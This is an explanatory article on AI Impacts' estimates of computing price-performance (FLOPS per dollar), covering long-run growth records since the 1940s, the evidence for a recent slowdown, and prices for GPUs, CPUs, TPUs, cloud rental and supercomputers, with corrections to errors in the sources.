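# AI Impacts' record of computing power per dollar and the evidence that its growth slowed

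## What FLOPS per dollar measures and how a growth rate is read from it

The price-performance of a computer is its speed divided by the price of its hardware. This ratio has grown roughly exponentially since the 1940s. Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) often rely on that growth because it determines when a given amount of computing becomes affordable. Between 2015 and 2020, the research group AI Impacts gathered figures on price-performance from public records of chips, computers and prices. It concluded that a tenfold gain, which had taken about four years, now took ten or more.

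Katja Grace and Paul Christiano started AI Impacts in 2014. It grew out of an experiment in ranking charitable causes by structured argument, in which they noticed how little research existed on the risks from AI. AI Impacts has three regular staff and is based at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California. Its funders include the Future of Humanity Institute and the Open Philanthropy Project. It mostly publishes web pages, each on one question, which the staff keep revising. A page can therefore contain figures newer than its publication date. For example, one from April 2015 gives prices for November 2017.

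*Price performance Moore's Law seems slow* (Grace, 2017) explains that hardware prices are worth checking because people who make predictions about AI often assume that computing will keep getting cheaper at its usual rate, and anyone can look up whether it has. (Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years; the "price-performance" version is a nickname for the trend in computing per dollar.) According to AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017), forecasters used the trend to work out when the hardware for an AI mind would become cheap, so a break in it was one of the main ways their dates could be wrong. Checking the trend is harder than it sounds, because "speed" and "price" each have more than one meaning.

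### Speed

Computers usually store numbers with a fractional part in floating-point form, as a string of digits plus an exponent, much like scientific notation. FLOPS stands for floating-point operations per second, where an operation is one addition or multiplication of such numbers. One GFLOPS is a billion of these operations per second, and one TFLOPS is a trillion. Older records use MIPS, million instructions per second, which counts every kind of instruction a general-purpose processor (CPU) carries out. FLOPS grew more slowly than MIPS in data that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published in 2008, which AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) cites. In that data, FLOPS grew as MIPS to the power 0.89, so a tenfold rise in MIPS went with a rise of about 7.8 times in FLOPS.

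Most of the recent figures are for graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that run many calculations in parallel. Engineers designed them to draw images, and AI developers now use them to train models.

A chip's peak performance is calculated from its specifications, without running a program. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) reproduces the calculation for Nvidia's K40m. That GPU has 15 processor blocks, each with 64 arithmetic units for 64-bit numbers. Every unit completes one combined multiply-and-add per clock cycle, which counts as two operations, and the clock runs at 745 million cycles per second. The peak is therefore 15 × 64 × 2 × 745 million operations per second, or 1.43 TFLOPS. Measured performance is what a chip achieves on an actual task, such as the LINPACK benchmark, which times the solution of a large system of linear equations. It is lower than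 the peak, mainly because the arithmetic units spend part of their time waiting for data.

AI Impacts preferred measured speeds but mostly had to use peak speeds for GPUs. It assumed that the gap between the two stays roughly constant over time, so that using peak speeds changes the level of price-performance but does not affect its growth rate. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) also uses peak figures, because no benchmark covers every chip since 2007. The assumption may not hold. Training of the language model Llama 3.1 reached 38 to 43% of peak on Nvidia's H100, according to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026), while *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 21% for pretraining on the newer B300. Different models and software could explain all of that difference. But if the typical share did fall from 40%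 to 21%, the loss would be more than a quarter of an order of magnitude, where one order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

Precision matters as much. Double precision uses 64 bits for each number, single precision (FP32) 32 bits and half precision (FP16) 16 bits. The number's digits take up 23 of the bits in single precision and 10 in half precision. Nvidia's *What's the Difference Between Single-, Double-, Multi- and Mixed-Precision Computing?* explains that more bits require more computing, memory and power. AI work often does well enough with fewer. Del Sozzo and colleagues write that halving the bits usually doubles the speed. Since 2017 Nvidia has also built Tensor Cores into many of its GPUs. These units do only the multiply-and-add operations (fused multiply-adds, or FMAs) used in neural networks, many at a time. A series that switches from single to half precision halfway through,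 or starts to count Tensor Core operations, will show a jump even if a buyer's single-precision program runs no faster per dollar than before.

### Price

The launch price, which AI Impacts calls the release price, is the maker's recommended price when the hardware comes out. The market price, which it calls the active price, is what shops charge at some later date. Launch prices are easier to match to a specific chip and date, but they miss the discounts that can make a two-year-old card the best buy. AI Impacts therefore regarded market prices as closer to what users pay.

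The prices used usually cover only the chip or card. According to AI Impacts' *Current FLOPS prices* (2015), a complete server in 2015 cost about 36% more than the four processors inside it, not including electricity. Such extra costs don't affect the growth rate as long as they stay a constant share of the total, but inflation does. If price-performance grows by 20% a year in dollars not adjusted for inflation, and general prices rise by 2%, it grows by 22.4% in constant dollars. AI Impacts' 2020 study uses constant dollars, while Del Sozzo and colleagues use unadjusted dollars.

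### From prices to a growth rate

Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor every year. Its logarithm therefore rises by the same amount every year, and a plot of the logarithm against time is a straight line. To find the rate, an analyst divides each machine's FLOPS by its price, takes the base-10 logarithm, plots it against the date, and fits the line

log₁₀(FLOPS per dollar) = a + b × (time in years)

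by least squares, which means choosing a and b so that the squared vertical distances between the points and the line add up to as little as possible. The slope b is the number of orders of magnitude gained per year, and 1/b is the number of years per tenfold gain. Plotting dollars per FLOPS gives the same line upside down. For some long records AI Impacts took a shortcut and divided the number of years by the orders of magnitude between the first point and the last.

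Authors publish their rates as yearly growth, as a yearly fall in price or as a doubling time. All three convert to years per tenfold gain, where "ln" is the natural logarithm and ln 10 is 2.303:

| Published figure | Years per tenfold gain | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-performance grows by a fraction g a year | ln 10 / ln(1 + g) | 55% growth: 2.303 / 0.438 | 5.3 years |
| Price per FLOPS falls by a fraction d a year | ln 10 / −ln(1 − d) | 17% fall: 2.303 / 0.186 | 12.4 years |
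| Price-performance doubles every D years | 3.32 × D | 2.5-year doubling: 3.32 × 2.5 | 8.3 years |

The factor 3.32 appears because 2 raised to the power of 3.32 is about 10. The 55% is an average since 1940 that the economist William Nordhaus calculated in 2001. The 17% is AI Impacts' own figure for GPUs at launch prices, which it converts to about 12.5 years.

A percentage fall in price produces a larger percentage rise in computing power per dollar. When the price per FLOPS falls by 17%, a dollar buys 1/0.83 times as much, a gain of 20.5%. Using 17% as the annual growth rate gives 14.7 years for a tenfold increase, but the correct figure is 12.4. This mistake has probably appeared in print. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, lists AI Impacts' 2020 study in a table of earlier work at 14.7 years for single precision, and the same mistake reproduces the table's two other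 entries for that study to the decimal.

Doubling and tenfold times are also less certain for slow trends. For a slope β in natural logarithms, Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate the error of a doubling time as the error of β multiplied by ln 2/β². For the tenfold time, ln 10 replaces ln 2. Because the formula divides by β², the same error in the slope produces nine times as many years of uncertainty when a tenfold gain takes twelve years as when it takes four.

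### All products or only the cheapest

An analyst can fit the line through every chip on a list, or only through the price-performance frontier, the hardware with the lowest price per FLOPS at each date. AI Impacts wanted to measure the frontier, which suits a forecast of when some large computation will become affordable, since a buyer who cares only about cost will ignore worse deals. A line fitted through all products describes the typical product, and its slope can change just because makers release more expensive cards in some years than in others.

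The growth rate depends on whether the fit includes all GPUs or only the best ones. Across 470 GPUs from 2006 to 2021, Epoch AI found that FLOPS per dollar took 8.2 years to grow tenfold, compared with 9.8 years for the best GPU of each month. But the second fit uses only 57 of the GPUs. By Epoch AI's count, AI Impacts' frontier for half-precision multiply-adds rested on just nine points, which Epoch AI considered too few for a reliable rate.

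Frontiers are also sensitive to pricing errors, because a search for the lowest price picks up any that are mistakenly low. In archived lists from Passmark, a benchmarking site, AI Impacts saw outstanding bargains appear and then vanish. This suggested errors, since a real advance in hardware that was on sale in 2012 should still have been on sale in 2013. AI Impacts therefore tracked the 95th percentile of the list instead of the best entry.

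Del Sozzo and colleagues use "top" differently, to mean the fastest GPUs of each year, whatever their price. Launch prices of these GPUs rose by 22.7% a year, against 14.8% for all of Nvidia's datacentre GPUs, so their speed per dollar grew more slowly than the average. A newer series from Epoch AI averages price-performance across chips, weighting each chip by what buyers spent on it. At the end of 2025, that average was well under half the price-performance of Google's TPU v6e, though Epoch AI prices the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, which makes the TPU look better.

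### Why a short trend needs better data

Grace thought that long-run charts of computing survive on poor data because they cover ten or fifteen orders of magnitude. She wanted to know about the last few years, when the whole gain might be a factor of three and errors in the data could hide it completely. The arithmetic bears her out. Suppose that the total gain over a period is wrong by half an order of magnitude, a factor of about three, in either direction:

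| True years per tenfold gain | Period | True gain, orders of magnitude | Years per tenfold gain an analyst would read off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 years | 12.5 | 3.8 to 4.2 |
| 12 | 50 years | 4.2 | 10.7 to 13.6 |
| 4 | 6 years | 1.5 | 3 to 6 |
| 12 | 6 years | 0.5 | 6 to no gain at all |

The fast and slow trends are easy to tell apart over fifty years of data, but over only six years, either can appear to be a tenfold gain every six years.

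Fitting a line through many machines reduces the error in the growth rate, because independent errors partly cancel. With n machines spread evenly over L years, each off by a typical error s, the standard error of the slope is about 3.46 × s / (L × √n). Suppose the true trend is a tenfold gain every twelve years, and 25 machines are each typically off by half an order of magnitude. One standard error either way then gives a range of 11 to 13 years per tenfold gain if the machines span fifty years, and 7 to 39 if they span six. Matching the fifty-year precision over six years would take about seventy times as many machines.

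Not all errors cancel. AI Impacts found that versions of Geekbench, another benchmark, disagreed by a factor of five, or 0.7 of an order of magnitude. If the version changes partway through a six-year series, all later points shift together, and adding more machines to the data will not reveal the shift.

The straight line itself may also be the wrong model, because least squares treats each departure from the trend as temporary. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested this assumption by forecasting from past dates in the cost records of 53 technologies. A random walk with drift, in which each year's surprise permanently changes the cost, forecast better on average, especially over short horizons. In such a process, the best estimate of the rate depends only on the first and last points, so the machines in between add much less certainty than the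 formula above implies.

A recent example is the computing power bought by the average dollar spent on AI chips. Epoch AI fitted a line through twelve quarters, from 2023 to the end of 2025, and found growth of 49% a year, or a tenfold gain every 5.8 years (90% interval 4.5 to 7.5 years). Growth had been 6% a year until mid-2024, so an analyst who stopped there would have reported a tenfold gain every forty years. Nvidia's next generation of chips took over the market shortly afterward.

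AI Impacts published its main pages on the price of computing in this order:

- *Trends in the cost of computing* (10 March 2015), on the long-run record
- *Current FLOPS prices* (1 April 2015, with later revisions), on what each kind of machine cost
- *Index of articles about hardware* (26 July 2015)
- *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (11 November 2017), followed on 26 November by Grace's blog post
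- *2015 FLOPS prices* (18 January 2018), which preserves most of the text of the April 2015 page
- *2018 price of performance by Tensor Processing Units* (February 2018), on Google's own AI chips
- *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (25 March 2020), with Asya Bergal as primary author

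## Long-run records from the 1940s to 2014

AI Impacts' first page on the subject, *Trends in the cost of computing*, collects growth rates from records that other people compiled. AI Impacts took three long-run figures from four such records. Since the 1940s, MIPS per dollar had grown tenfold about every five years, and FLOPS per dollar about every 7.7 years. Over the last 25 years, both had grown faster, tenfold about every four years. AI Impacts later treated the four-year figure as the normal pace and compared newer hardware with it.

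Nordhaus's *The Progress of Computing* (2001) follows the cost of calculation from clerks with pencils to personal computers. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a report on simulating a human brain in software, fits separate trends to MIPS and FLOPS. Muehlhauser and Rieber's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (2014) extends a third record to 2014. The fourth record is a Wikipedia list of the cheapest hardware that delivers one GFLOPS, which AI Impacts' *Wikipedia history of GFLOPS costs* reproduces as it stood in November 2017.

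| Record | Machines | Unit of speed | Period | Years per tenfold gain, whole period | Years per tenfold gain, latest part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | 107, from hand calculation to PCs | MIPS equivalent | 1940–2001 | 5.3 | 3.9 (since 1980) |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | John McCallum's list of computers | MIPS | 1940s to about 2002 | 5.6 (5.3–5.9) | 3.5 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | the same list | FLOPS, LINPACK benchmark | to about 2002 | 7.7 (6.5–9.2) | none calculated |
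| Muehlhauser and Rieber | older computers, then CPUs | MIPS | 1940–2014 | 5.2 | 4.0 (since 2000) |
| Wikipedia | about a dozen systems | GFLOPS, peak and measured | 1961–2015 | 3.9 | 3.2 (since 1997) |

### Where the data came from

Much of this data goes back to Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University who wanted to know when computers would match the human brain. Moravec (1998), in *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, plotted the MIPS per $1,000 of 150 machines from 1900 to 1997. The July 2001 version of Nordhaus's paper draws heavily on Moravec's figures. Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee also took most of the computing data in their 2006 collection of technology records from him. Muehlhauser and Rieber started from that collection because they could not find the sources of a better-known chart by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. They added recent processors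 from hardware sites such as Tom's Hardware and CPU-World.

Sandberg and Bostrom used a different list, which John McCallum maintains online. AI Impacts saw no sign that McCallum had drawn directly on Moravec, though it suspected that both had used similar records. The three MIPS rates of 5.3, 5.2 and 5.6 years come from only two lists, so their agreement is useful but weaker evidence than three separate confirmations would be.

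The two lists also merged over time. Nordhaus (2002), in a revision of *The Progress of Computing*, expanded the data to 187 machines and added McCallum's figures. Nearly half of the machines in the appendix still have Moravec's original speed rating. For 1998 to 2001, the record consists of one Dell computer a year, each rated with McCallum's index.

Nordhaus found that Moravec had documented little and that some of his data was wrong, so Nordhaus and his assistant Eric Weese checked the machines against manuals and histories. They found no reliable price for some of the early ones. The EDSAC, which Cambridge University completed in 1949, must have cost between £2,500 and $1 million, a roughly hundredfold range. They kept Moravec's figure of $100,000. The price given for the Zuse Z1, a German machine of 1938, is the cost of rebuilding it in 1989. The cost of the Harvard Mark II, a machine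 of 1948, is marked "highly suspect" in its note because it came from Moravec.

Estimates of early machines' speeds differed by up to a factor of three, but errors of this size have little effect on a growth rate measured over sixty years. In the July 2001 version, the cost of a calculation fell by 11.7 orders of magnitude between 1940 and 2001. If the speed estimates for all the 1940 machines were off by a factor of three in the same direction, the rate would still lie between 5.0 and 5.4 years per tenfold gain.

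### What Nordhaus measured

No single test can time both a mechanical calculator and a Pentium, so Nordhaus joined several measures end to end. For many of the early machines he used a formula of Moravec's, which estimates how many bits of information a machine produces per second. In the 2002 version it reads:

MIPS = 0.05 × (6 + log₂(memory in bits) + word length in bits) / (average time per operation in microseconds)

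The average assumes seven additions for every multiplication. The EDSAC had 36-bit words and about 2,300 bytes of memory, and it did 710 additions or 190 multiplications a second. An average operation took 1,890 microseconds, which gives about 0.0015 MIPS. For computers since the 1980s, Nordhaus relied mainly on benchmarks, which time a set of programs. He scaled the results so that the VAX-11/780, a minicomputer of 1978, counts as 1 MIPS.

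A chained index like this could accumulate error at each join. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, tested for this by having a colleague run 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions on a Dell PC. The PC was 470 billion times as fast as a person with pencil and paper by Moravec's formula, and 410 billion times as fast by the chained index. The two figures differ by 0.06 orders of magnitude out of more than eleven.

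The choice of benchmark matters much more over a single decade. Between 1992 and 2002, performance per dollar grew tenfold every 3.7 years on Nordhaus's index but every 4.4 years on WorldBench, a test built around ordinary PC programs. The US government's price index for computers and peripherals implies that tenfold growth took almost thirteen years at the 1990 to 2004 rate. Part of that gap arises because the government's index tracks component prices and also covers equipment such as printers, which got cheaper more slowly.

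Nordhaus's prices are for whole computers. In late 2005, an $809 Dell contained a $218 Pentium 4, and the rest of the price covered the disk, case, software and assembly. He estimated that leaving out these other items would raise the rate of price decline since 1965 only from 45% to 48% a year in logarithmic terms, which shortens the time for a tenfold gain in computing power per dollar from 5.1 to 4.8 years. Prices in later data on graphics cards cover different things, so the long-run records may not be a fair baseline for them.

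AI Impacts noticed that the vertical axis of Nordhaus's main chart was about seven orders of magnitude away from other sources, and thought he had mislabelled it. He probably calculated the cost of using a computer, whereas other sources give the cost of buying one. A Dell workstation of 2000 cost $2,340 in 1996 dollars and ran at 1,840 MIPS, so a buyer paid $1.27 per MIPS. Nordhaus's appendix gives $0.00000006 for the same machine, about 21 million times less, which is the cost of carrying out one million operations. He assumed that a computer works 2,000 hours a year, or 7.2 million seconds, and that only a fraction of its price counts as a cost in any one year. A table in the July 2001 version of his paper is headed "total cost per million calculations", while the caption of the chart that AI Impacts reproduced refers to operations per second.

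A constant factor of 21 million would not affect the growth rate, but the factor varies a little because Nordhaus's cost includes running the machine as well as owning it. The purchase accounted for 96% of the total cost for an IBM 360/75 of 1966 and 58% for the Dell. Hardware prices alone therefore fell slightly faster than his series, by about 0.2 orders of magnitude over the 34 years between the two machines.

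### Why FLOPS grew more slowly than MIPS

For growth in FLOPS per dollar since the 1940s, AI Impacts chose the rate from Sandberg and Bostrom's fit, 7.7 years per tenfold gain, over the 3.9 years from Wikipedia's list. It did so because Wikipedia had only two entries from before 1990, while Sandberg and Bostrom had hundreds.

The choice was sound, because Wikipedia's long-run rate depends almost entirely on the first machine in its list. AI Impacts calculated the rate from a price drop of 14 orders of magnitude between 1961 and 2015. The November 2017 version of the list starts with about 2,400 IBM 7030 supercomputers at $7.78 million each, or $145.5 billion per GFLOPS in 2013 dollars. The drop from that price to $0.08 in January 2015 is only 12.3 orders of magnitude, or 4.4 years per tenfold gain. The entries from 1997 to 2015 still match the 5.7 orders of magnitude that AI Impacts had calculated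 for that period. Wikipedia's editors had evidently changed the starting point after AI Impacts made its calculation, which changed the rate for the whole half-century.

Sandberg and Bostrom used a bootstrap to find a 95% interval of 6.5 to 9.2 years for their figure. They drew random samples of machines from the list, allowing repeats, fitted a line to each sample, and took the range that contains 95% of the slopes. The interval shows how much the rate depends on which machines happen to be on the list, but it does not account for an error that all of them share.

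The interval for MIPS, 5.3 to 5.9 years, does not overlap the FLOPS interval, so the difference between the units is unlikely to be chance. The 0.89 power relation between FLOPS and MIPS, which AI Impacts pointed to, explains only a small part of the difference. If machines had kept the same price and only their speed had grown, this relation would turn 5.6 years into 6.3. Computers also became cheaper, which makes the effect even smaller. Much of the remaining gap may come from the choice of machines, since the FLOPS trend can include only those with a LINPACK result.

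Converting MIPS to MFLOPS (millions of FLOPS) is also imprecise. Grace (2015) gives the relation as MFLOPS = 2.3 × MIPS^0.89, which puts a 1,000-MIPS computer at about 1,080 MFLOPS. Nordhaus estimated two to three MIPS per MFLOPS, which puts the same computer at 330 to 500 MFLOPS. Grace considered rough comparability good enough because an order of magnitude corresponded to only about four years of progress. At that rate, the two conversions differ by one to two years of progress.

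### Earlier slow periods

The pace of growth changed over the periods these long-run averages cover. Moravec's chart shows a thousandfold gain every twenty years at first and every ten years by the 1990s, so the time per tenfold gain fell from 6.7 years to 3.3. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested six series from Koh and Magee's collection, including the speed of computation, and rejected a constant exponential rate for all six.

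Growth did not simply accelerate, either. AI Impacts cites Nordhaus for growth of less than 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s, which means almost nine years or more per tenfold gain. He estimated the rate of each decade by fitting a line that may bend every ten years. His three versions give these results, in years per tenfold gain:

| Decade | July 2001 version | March 2002 version | 2007 version (each decade starts five years later) |
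|---|---|---|---|
| 1940s | 4.1 | 4.5 | 5.1 |
| 1950s | 5.4 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| 1960s | 12.1 | 8.7 | 6.3 |
| 1970s | 7.4 | 9.1 | 10.7 |
| 1980s | 3.6 | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| 1990s | 3.8 | 3.9 | 3.8 |

All three versions show a period of slow growth followed by a fast one, but they differ on when growth was slowest. It was slowest in the 1960s in the July 2001 version and from 1975 to 1985 in the 2007 version. Sandberg and Bostrom, using McCallum's list, also found that growth in MIPS per dollar slowed in the 1970s and 1980s. Nordhaus used that list too, which may explain the later dates in his 2007 version.

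Over the two slow decades together, a tenfold gain took an average of 9.2, 8.9 and 8.0 years in the three versions. Nordhaus's revisions therefore changed the twenty-year estimate by about one year, but could change the estimate for a single decade by several years, even with dozens of machines per decade.

Nordhaus could not establish the cause or exact timing of the slowdown. The slowdown ended as microprocessors and personal computers spread, and the next decade was among the fastest on record. Computing had already gone through about twenty years in which a tenfold gain took eight or nine years, and then the pace more than doubled. A forecaster in 1980 who extended the trend of the previous two decades would have badly underestimated progress over the next two.

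The records for the years before 1940 hardly agree. Moravec describes a thousandfold gain over manual methods between 1900 and 1940, or a tenfold gain about every 13 years. Muehlhauser and Rieber's data shows a gain of 2.4 orders of magnitude in 48 years, or a tenfold gain every 20 years. Nordhaus's 2001 and 2002 regressions show the cost of calculation rising slightly before 1940, while his 2007 regression shows it falling slightly before 1945. AI Impacts called growth in this period "ambiguous and small" and started its long-run rates in the 1940s.

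### The four-year rate

AI Impacts reported that all four records gave 3.5 to 4 years per tenfold gain in recent decades. Its own figures fit that range, except that Wikipedia's prices since 1997 give 3.2 years. The records cover different spans, and only two continue past 2002. The four-year rate is therefore well supported for general-purpose computers in the 1980s and 1990s, where Moravec's and McCallum's lists agree. For the years just before the supposed slowdown, the evidence comes from Muehlhauser and Rieber's data and from Wikipedia.

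The evidence for FLOPS is even weaker. Sandberg and Bostrom had not published a recent rate for their FLOPS data, and AI Impacts did not derive one because the calculation was not straightforward. Wikipedia is therefore the only direct source for the claim that FLOPS per dollar grew tenfold every four years. The MIPS data support it indirectly. If the 0.89 relation still held and MIPS grew tenfold every four years, FLOPS would have taken at most 4.5 years to do the same.

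In Muehlhauser and Rieber's data, the base-10 logarithm of MIPS per dollar rose from about −0.7 in 2000 to 2.8 in 2014. That is 3.5 orders of magnitude, or a tenfold gain every four years. AI Impacts noticed that the series fell sharply in its last few years and seemed to include only CPUs, but Rieber and Muehlhauser judged that the trend was still exponential. The fall may be noise from a few expensive processors or the start of a real slowdown in CPUs. This is hard to settle because AI Impacts could no longer offer the raw data for download. The growth rate depends on the answer because it is calculated from only the two end points. A tenfold gain would take 3.5 years if the 2014 value were half an order of magnitude higher, and 4.7 years if it were that much lower.

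Muehlhauser and Rieber warned of "dark silicon", the growing share of a chip that has to stay switched off to keep it from overheating. Other trends in their post had already slowed. Processor clock speeds stopped growing exponentially in 2004. Memory chip capacity, which had once quadrupled every three years, only doubled between 2006 and 2010. Hard-disk prices rose after floods in Thailand in 2011 and then stayed fairly flat.

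AI Impacts called Wikipedia's list dubious. Many entries had no citation, and the list mixed peak speeds with measured ones. The price for 2015 was more than an order of magnitude below the prices the staff had found themselves, and they spent about half an hour trying to substantiate it without success.

The kind of hardware on the list also changes over time. After the Cray of 1984, the cheap systems are clusters of ordinary computers until 2007, and most of the later ones use graphics cards. Between August 2007 and March 2011, the price falls from $52 to $1.80 per GFLOPS, a factor of 29. Some of that drop is a one-time gain from moving to a different kind of chip.

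A more serious fault is that the numeric precision changes between entries. Dividing each system's price by its speed shows which precision the editors used:

| Date | System | Price | Peak speed | Listed price per GFLOPS | Precision used | Price per single-precision GFLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2012 | four Radeon 7970 cards | $3,000 | 16 TFLOPS single, 4 double | $0.75 | double | $0.19 |
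| January 2015 | one Radeon R9 295X2 card | $903 | 11.5 TFLOPS single | $0.08 | single | $0.08 |
| October 2017 | three RX Vega 64 cards | $2,050 | 75 TFLOPS half, 38 single | $0.03 | half | $0.05 |

The listed prices fall by a factor of 25 in just over five years, or tenfold every 3.7 years, which looks like the old trend continuing. Measured in single precision throughout, the price falls by a factor of only 3.5, or tenfold about every 9.5 years. The second figure is rough because it rests on two systems that Wikipedia's editors picked for unknown reasons, but it is close to the slower pace AI Impacts found in its own data. The fast trend in the listed prices in these years comes mostly from the switch from double to single to half precision.

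## What a GFLOPS cost on each kind of machine, bought or rented

To forecast when computing will become cheap, a forecaster needs to know its current price as well as a growth rate. In November 2017, AI Impacts estimated that a GFLOPS cost between $0.03 and $3 on GPUs. It wanted the figure both for its own sake and to check the trend data it had taken from others. The staff found no definitive list of the best deals, so they warned that their examples were probably not the cheapest.

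They priced each kind of machine separately, and added Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), chips designed for neural networks, in February 2018:

| Machine | Price per GFLOPS | What the price covers | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs, single precision | $0.03–0.3 | the card alone, at the recommended retail price | peak, with an allowance for lower real speeds |
| GPUs, double precision | $0.3–0.8 | the card alone | peak |
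| CPUs | $0.71 | the chip alone | measured with Geekbench |
| Google TPU | $0.95 | three years' rent, including server and electricity | Google's stated maximum |
| Top supercomputer | $2.94 | published cost of the machine, probably without electricity | measured with LINPACK |
| Amazon cloud | $158 | three years' rent paid in advance, including server and electricity | measured with Geekbench |

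The GPU range of $0.03 to $0.3 per GFLOPS reflects uncertainty about speed more than differences between products. AI Impacts took prices and peak speeds from Wikipedia's lists of graphics cards and of Intel's Xeon Phi, a similar kind of chip. The lowest price per GFLOPS was $0.03, and AI Impacts set the upper end at ten times that because it understood peak speeds to be anywhere from slightly optimistic to ten times too high. GPUs also reach these speeds only on work that splits into many identical calculations. The Xeon Phi could run a wider range of programs, but it was not among the cheapest hardware.

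AI Impacts writes that the cheapest prices for single and double precision were similar, but its table lists double precision at $0.3 to $0.8, at least ten times the lowest single-precision price. The table's figures are more plausible, because makers of gaming cards leave out most of the 64-bit arithmetic units, which games hardly use.

AI Impacts checked a few popular CPUs from the previous five years, using the version of Geekbench that gave relatively high speeds and therefore low prices per GFLOPS. Geekbench versions disagreed fivefold, and if the speeds used were too high by that factor, a GFLOPS would have cost $3.55. AI Impacts looked no further because CPUs seemed expensive compared with GPUs.

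The purchase prices exclude electricity, which AI Impacts estimated at around 10% of the hardware cost in 2015. Two examples come out slightly higher, at 13%. An Intel Xeon server chip cost $5,190 and, by AI Impacts' figure, drew 528 watts under load, so three years of electricity at $0.05 per kilowatt-hour would cost $694. The Titan supercomputer used $500 of electricity an hour, against about $4,000 an hour for the hardware. Leaving out electricity matters little because the estimates themselves are uncertain by a factor of ten.

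A larger error affects the first figure on the page. AI Impacts spreads its range of $0.03 to $3 over three years and gets $1.1 × 10⁻⁷ to $1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per GFLOPS-hour, the cost of running one GFLOPS for an hour. Three years have 26,280 hours, so the division should give:

- $0.03 / 26,280 = $1.1 × 10⁻⁶
- $3 / 26,280 = $1.1 × 10⁻⁴

Both published figures are ten times too low. They imply that a million GFLOPS for a year costs between $1,000 and $100,000, when the correct range is $10,000 to $1 million. Further down the same page, AI Impacts gives the cost of a GPU without this error, as $3.4 × 10⁻⁶ per GFLOPS-hour. That corresponds to $0.09 per GFLOPS, near the middle of its GPU range on a logarithmic scale.

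### Rented computers from Amazon and Google

To compare rent with purchase prices, AI Impacts assumed that hardware lasts three years and that the customer rents it for every hour of them:

price per GFLOPS = hourly rent × 26,280 / speed in GFLOPS

AI Impacts chose Amazon's c4.8xlarge virtual computer, which cost $0.621 an hour in October 2017 for a customer who paid three years in advance. In 2015, a user had reported that it scored 97.5 GFLOPS on a Geekbench test that multiplies large matrices of 64-bit numbers. Three years' rent comes to $16,320, or $167 per GFLOPS. AI Impacts' table lists $158, which would match about 24,800 hours of rent instead of the 26,280 hours in three years.

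The speed adds much more uncertainty than the hours. On other Geekbench tasks the same machine scored from 46 to 199 GFLOPS, so its price per GFLOPS could be from $82 to $355. AI Impacts also allowed for hardware that had become up to twice as fast since 2015 and for a Geekbench score up to ten times too low. Together these allowances could cut the price by up to a factor of twenty, to about $8.

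AI Impacts concluded that computing in the cloud cost 100 to 1,000 times as much as computing on GPUs. It doubted that electricity, buildings and staff could explain such a gap, and judged the cloud uncompetitive. But the cloud machine in the comparison, the c4.8xlarge, runs on Intel Xeon processors and has no GPU. The gap therefore includes the difference between CPUs and GPUs as well as the cost of renting, and the comparison doesn't show what renting a GPU cost.

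The Xeon from the electricity example allows a fairer comparison. It has 18 cores, and the Amazon machine's 36 virtual processors run two per core on 18 cores of the same generation. Three years' rent of $16,320 is about three times the chip's price of $5,190, but the rent also covered the memory, the rest of the server, electricity and maintenance. Renting a CPU was therefore expensive, but far less than a hundred times as expensive as buying one.

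The rented CPU still cost $167 per GFLOPS, 236 times as much as the cheapest CPU in AI Impacts' table, which cost $0.71. If renting accounts for a factor of three, a factor of about 75 remains. Part of that is because server chips are more expensive than desktop chips, and part is because AI Impacts took the two speeds from different versions of Geekbench, which give different results.

Google's TPU is a better guide to the cost of renting a specialised chip. In February 2018 Google began renting out TPUs at $6.50 an hour, advertising up to 180 TFLOPS for each four-chip TPU. Three years' rent is about $171,000. AI Impacts calculated that a dollar bought 1.05 GFLOPS, or $0.95 per GFLOPS.

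AI Impacts found this price surprisingly high because it had heard rumours that TPUs were especially cheap. It wrote that the TPU was not competitive with the cheapest GPUs "or even the cheapest cloud computing". The GPU comparison uses a rental price for the TPU and a purchase price for the GPUs. If renting cost about three times as much as buying, as with Amazon's CPUs, the TPU's $0.95 would correspond to a purchase price of roughly $0.30, the top of the GPU range. The remark about cloud computing conflicts with AI Impacts' own table, where Amazon's price is 166 times the TPU's.

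Google did not state the precision of the 180 TFLOPS figure in its announcement, so AI Impacts could not tell whether it was comparable with its other figures. The TPU's matrix units multiply 16-bit numbers, so its price per GFLOPS should be compared with half-precision prices. Comparing it with the single-precision prices of GPUs makes the TPU look cheaper than it is.

### Supercomputers

AI Impacts' *Price-performance trend in top supercomputers* (2017) uses measured speeds, the LINPACK results from the TOP500 list of the world's fastest machines. AI Impacts found prices for nine of the top ten, from what it called "a variety of less credible sources". The cheapest per GFLOPS was China's Sunway TaihuLight, at $2.94.

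The supercomputer price is about a hundred times the best GPU price, and AI Impacts did not know why. It expected measured speeds to be lower than peak speeds, but by a factor closer to two. Precision probably explains most of the rest. LINPACK runs in double precision, and AI Impacts' table puts double precision on GPUs at $0.3 to $0.8 per GFLOPS. The supercomputer costs four to ten times as much. Allowing a factor of two for measured speed leaves a gap of two to five times, and a supercomputer's price also has to cover memory, cabinets and the network that connects its processors.

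The best price had roughly halved in the previous four to five years, a rate of one tenfold gain every 13 to 17 years. AI Impacts was about to report a similarly slow pace for GPUs, but this trend is very weak support for it because it depends on the prices of only a few machines. If the true best price halved in 4.5 years but either the first or the last price was off by 50%, the calculated time for a tenfold gain could be anywhere from 9 to 36 years. Prices also fell unevenly. Japan's K computer of 2011 cost much more per GFLOPS than the later machines, and apparently more than earlier ones too.

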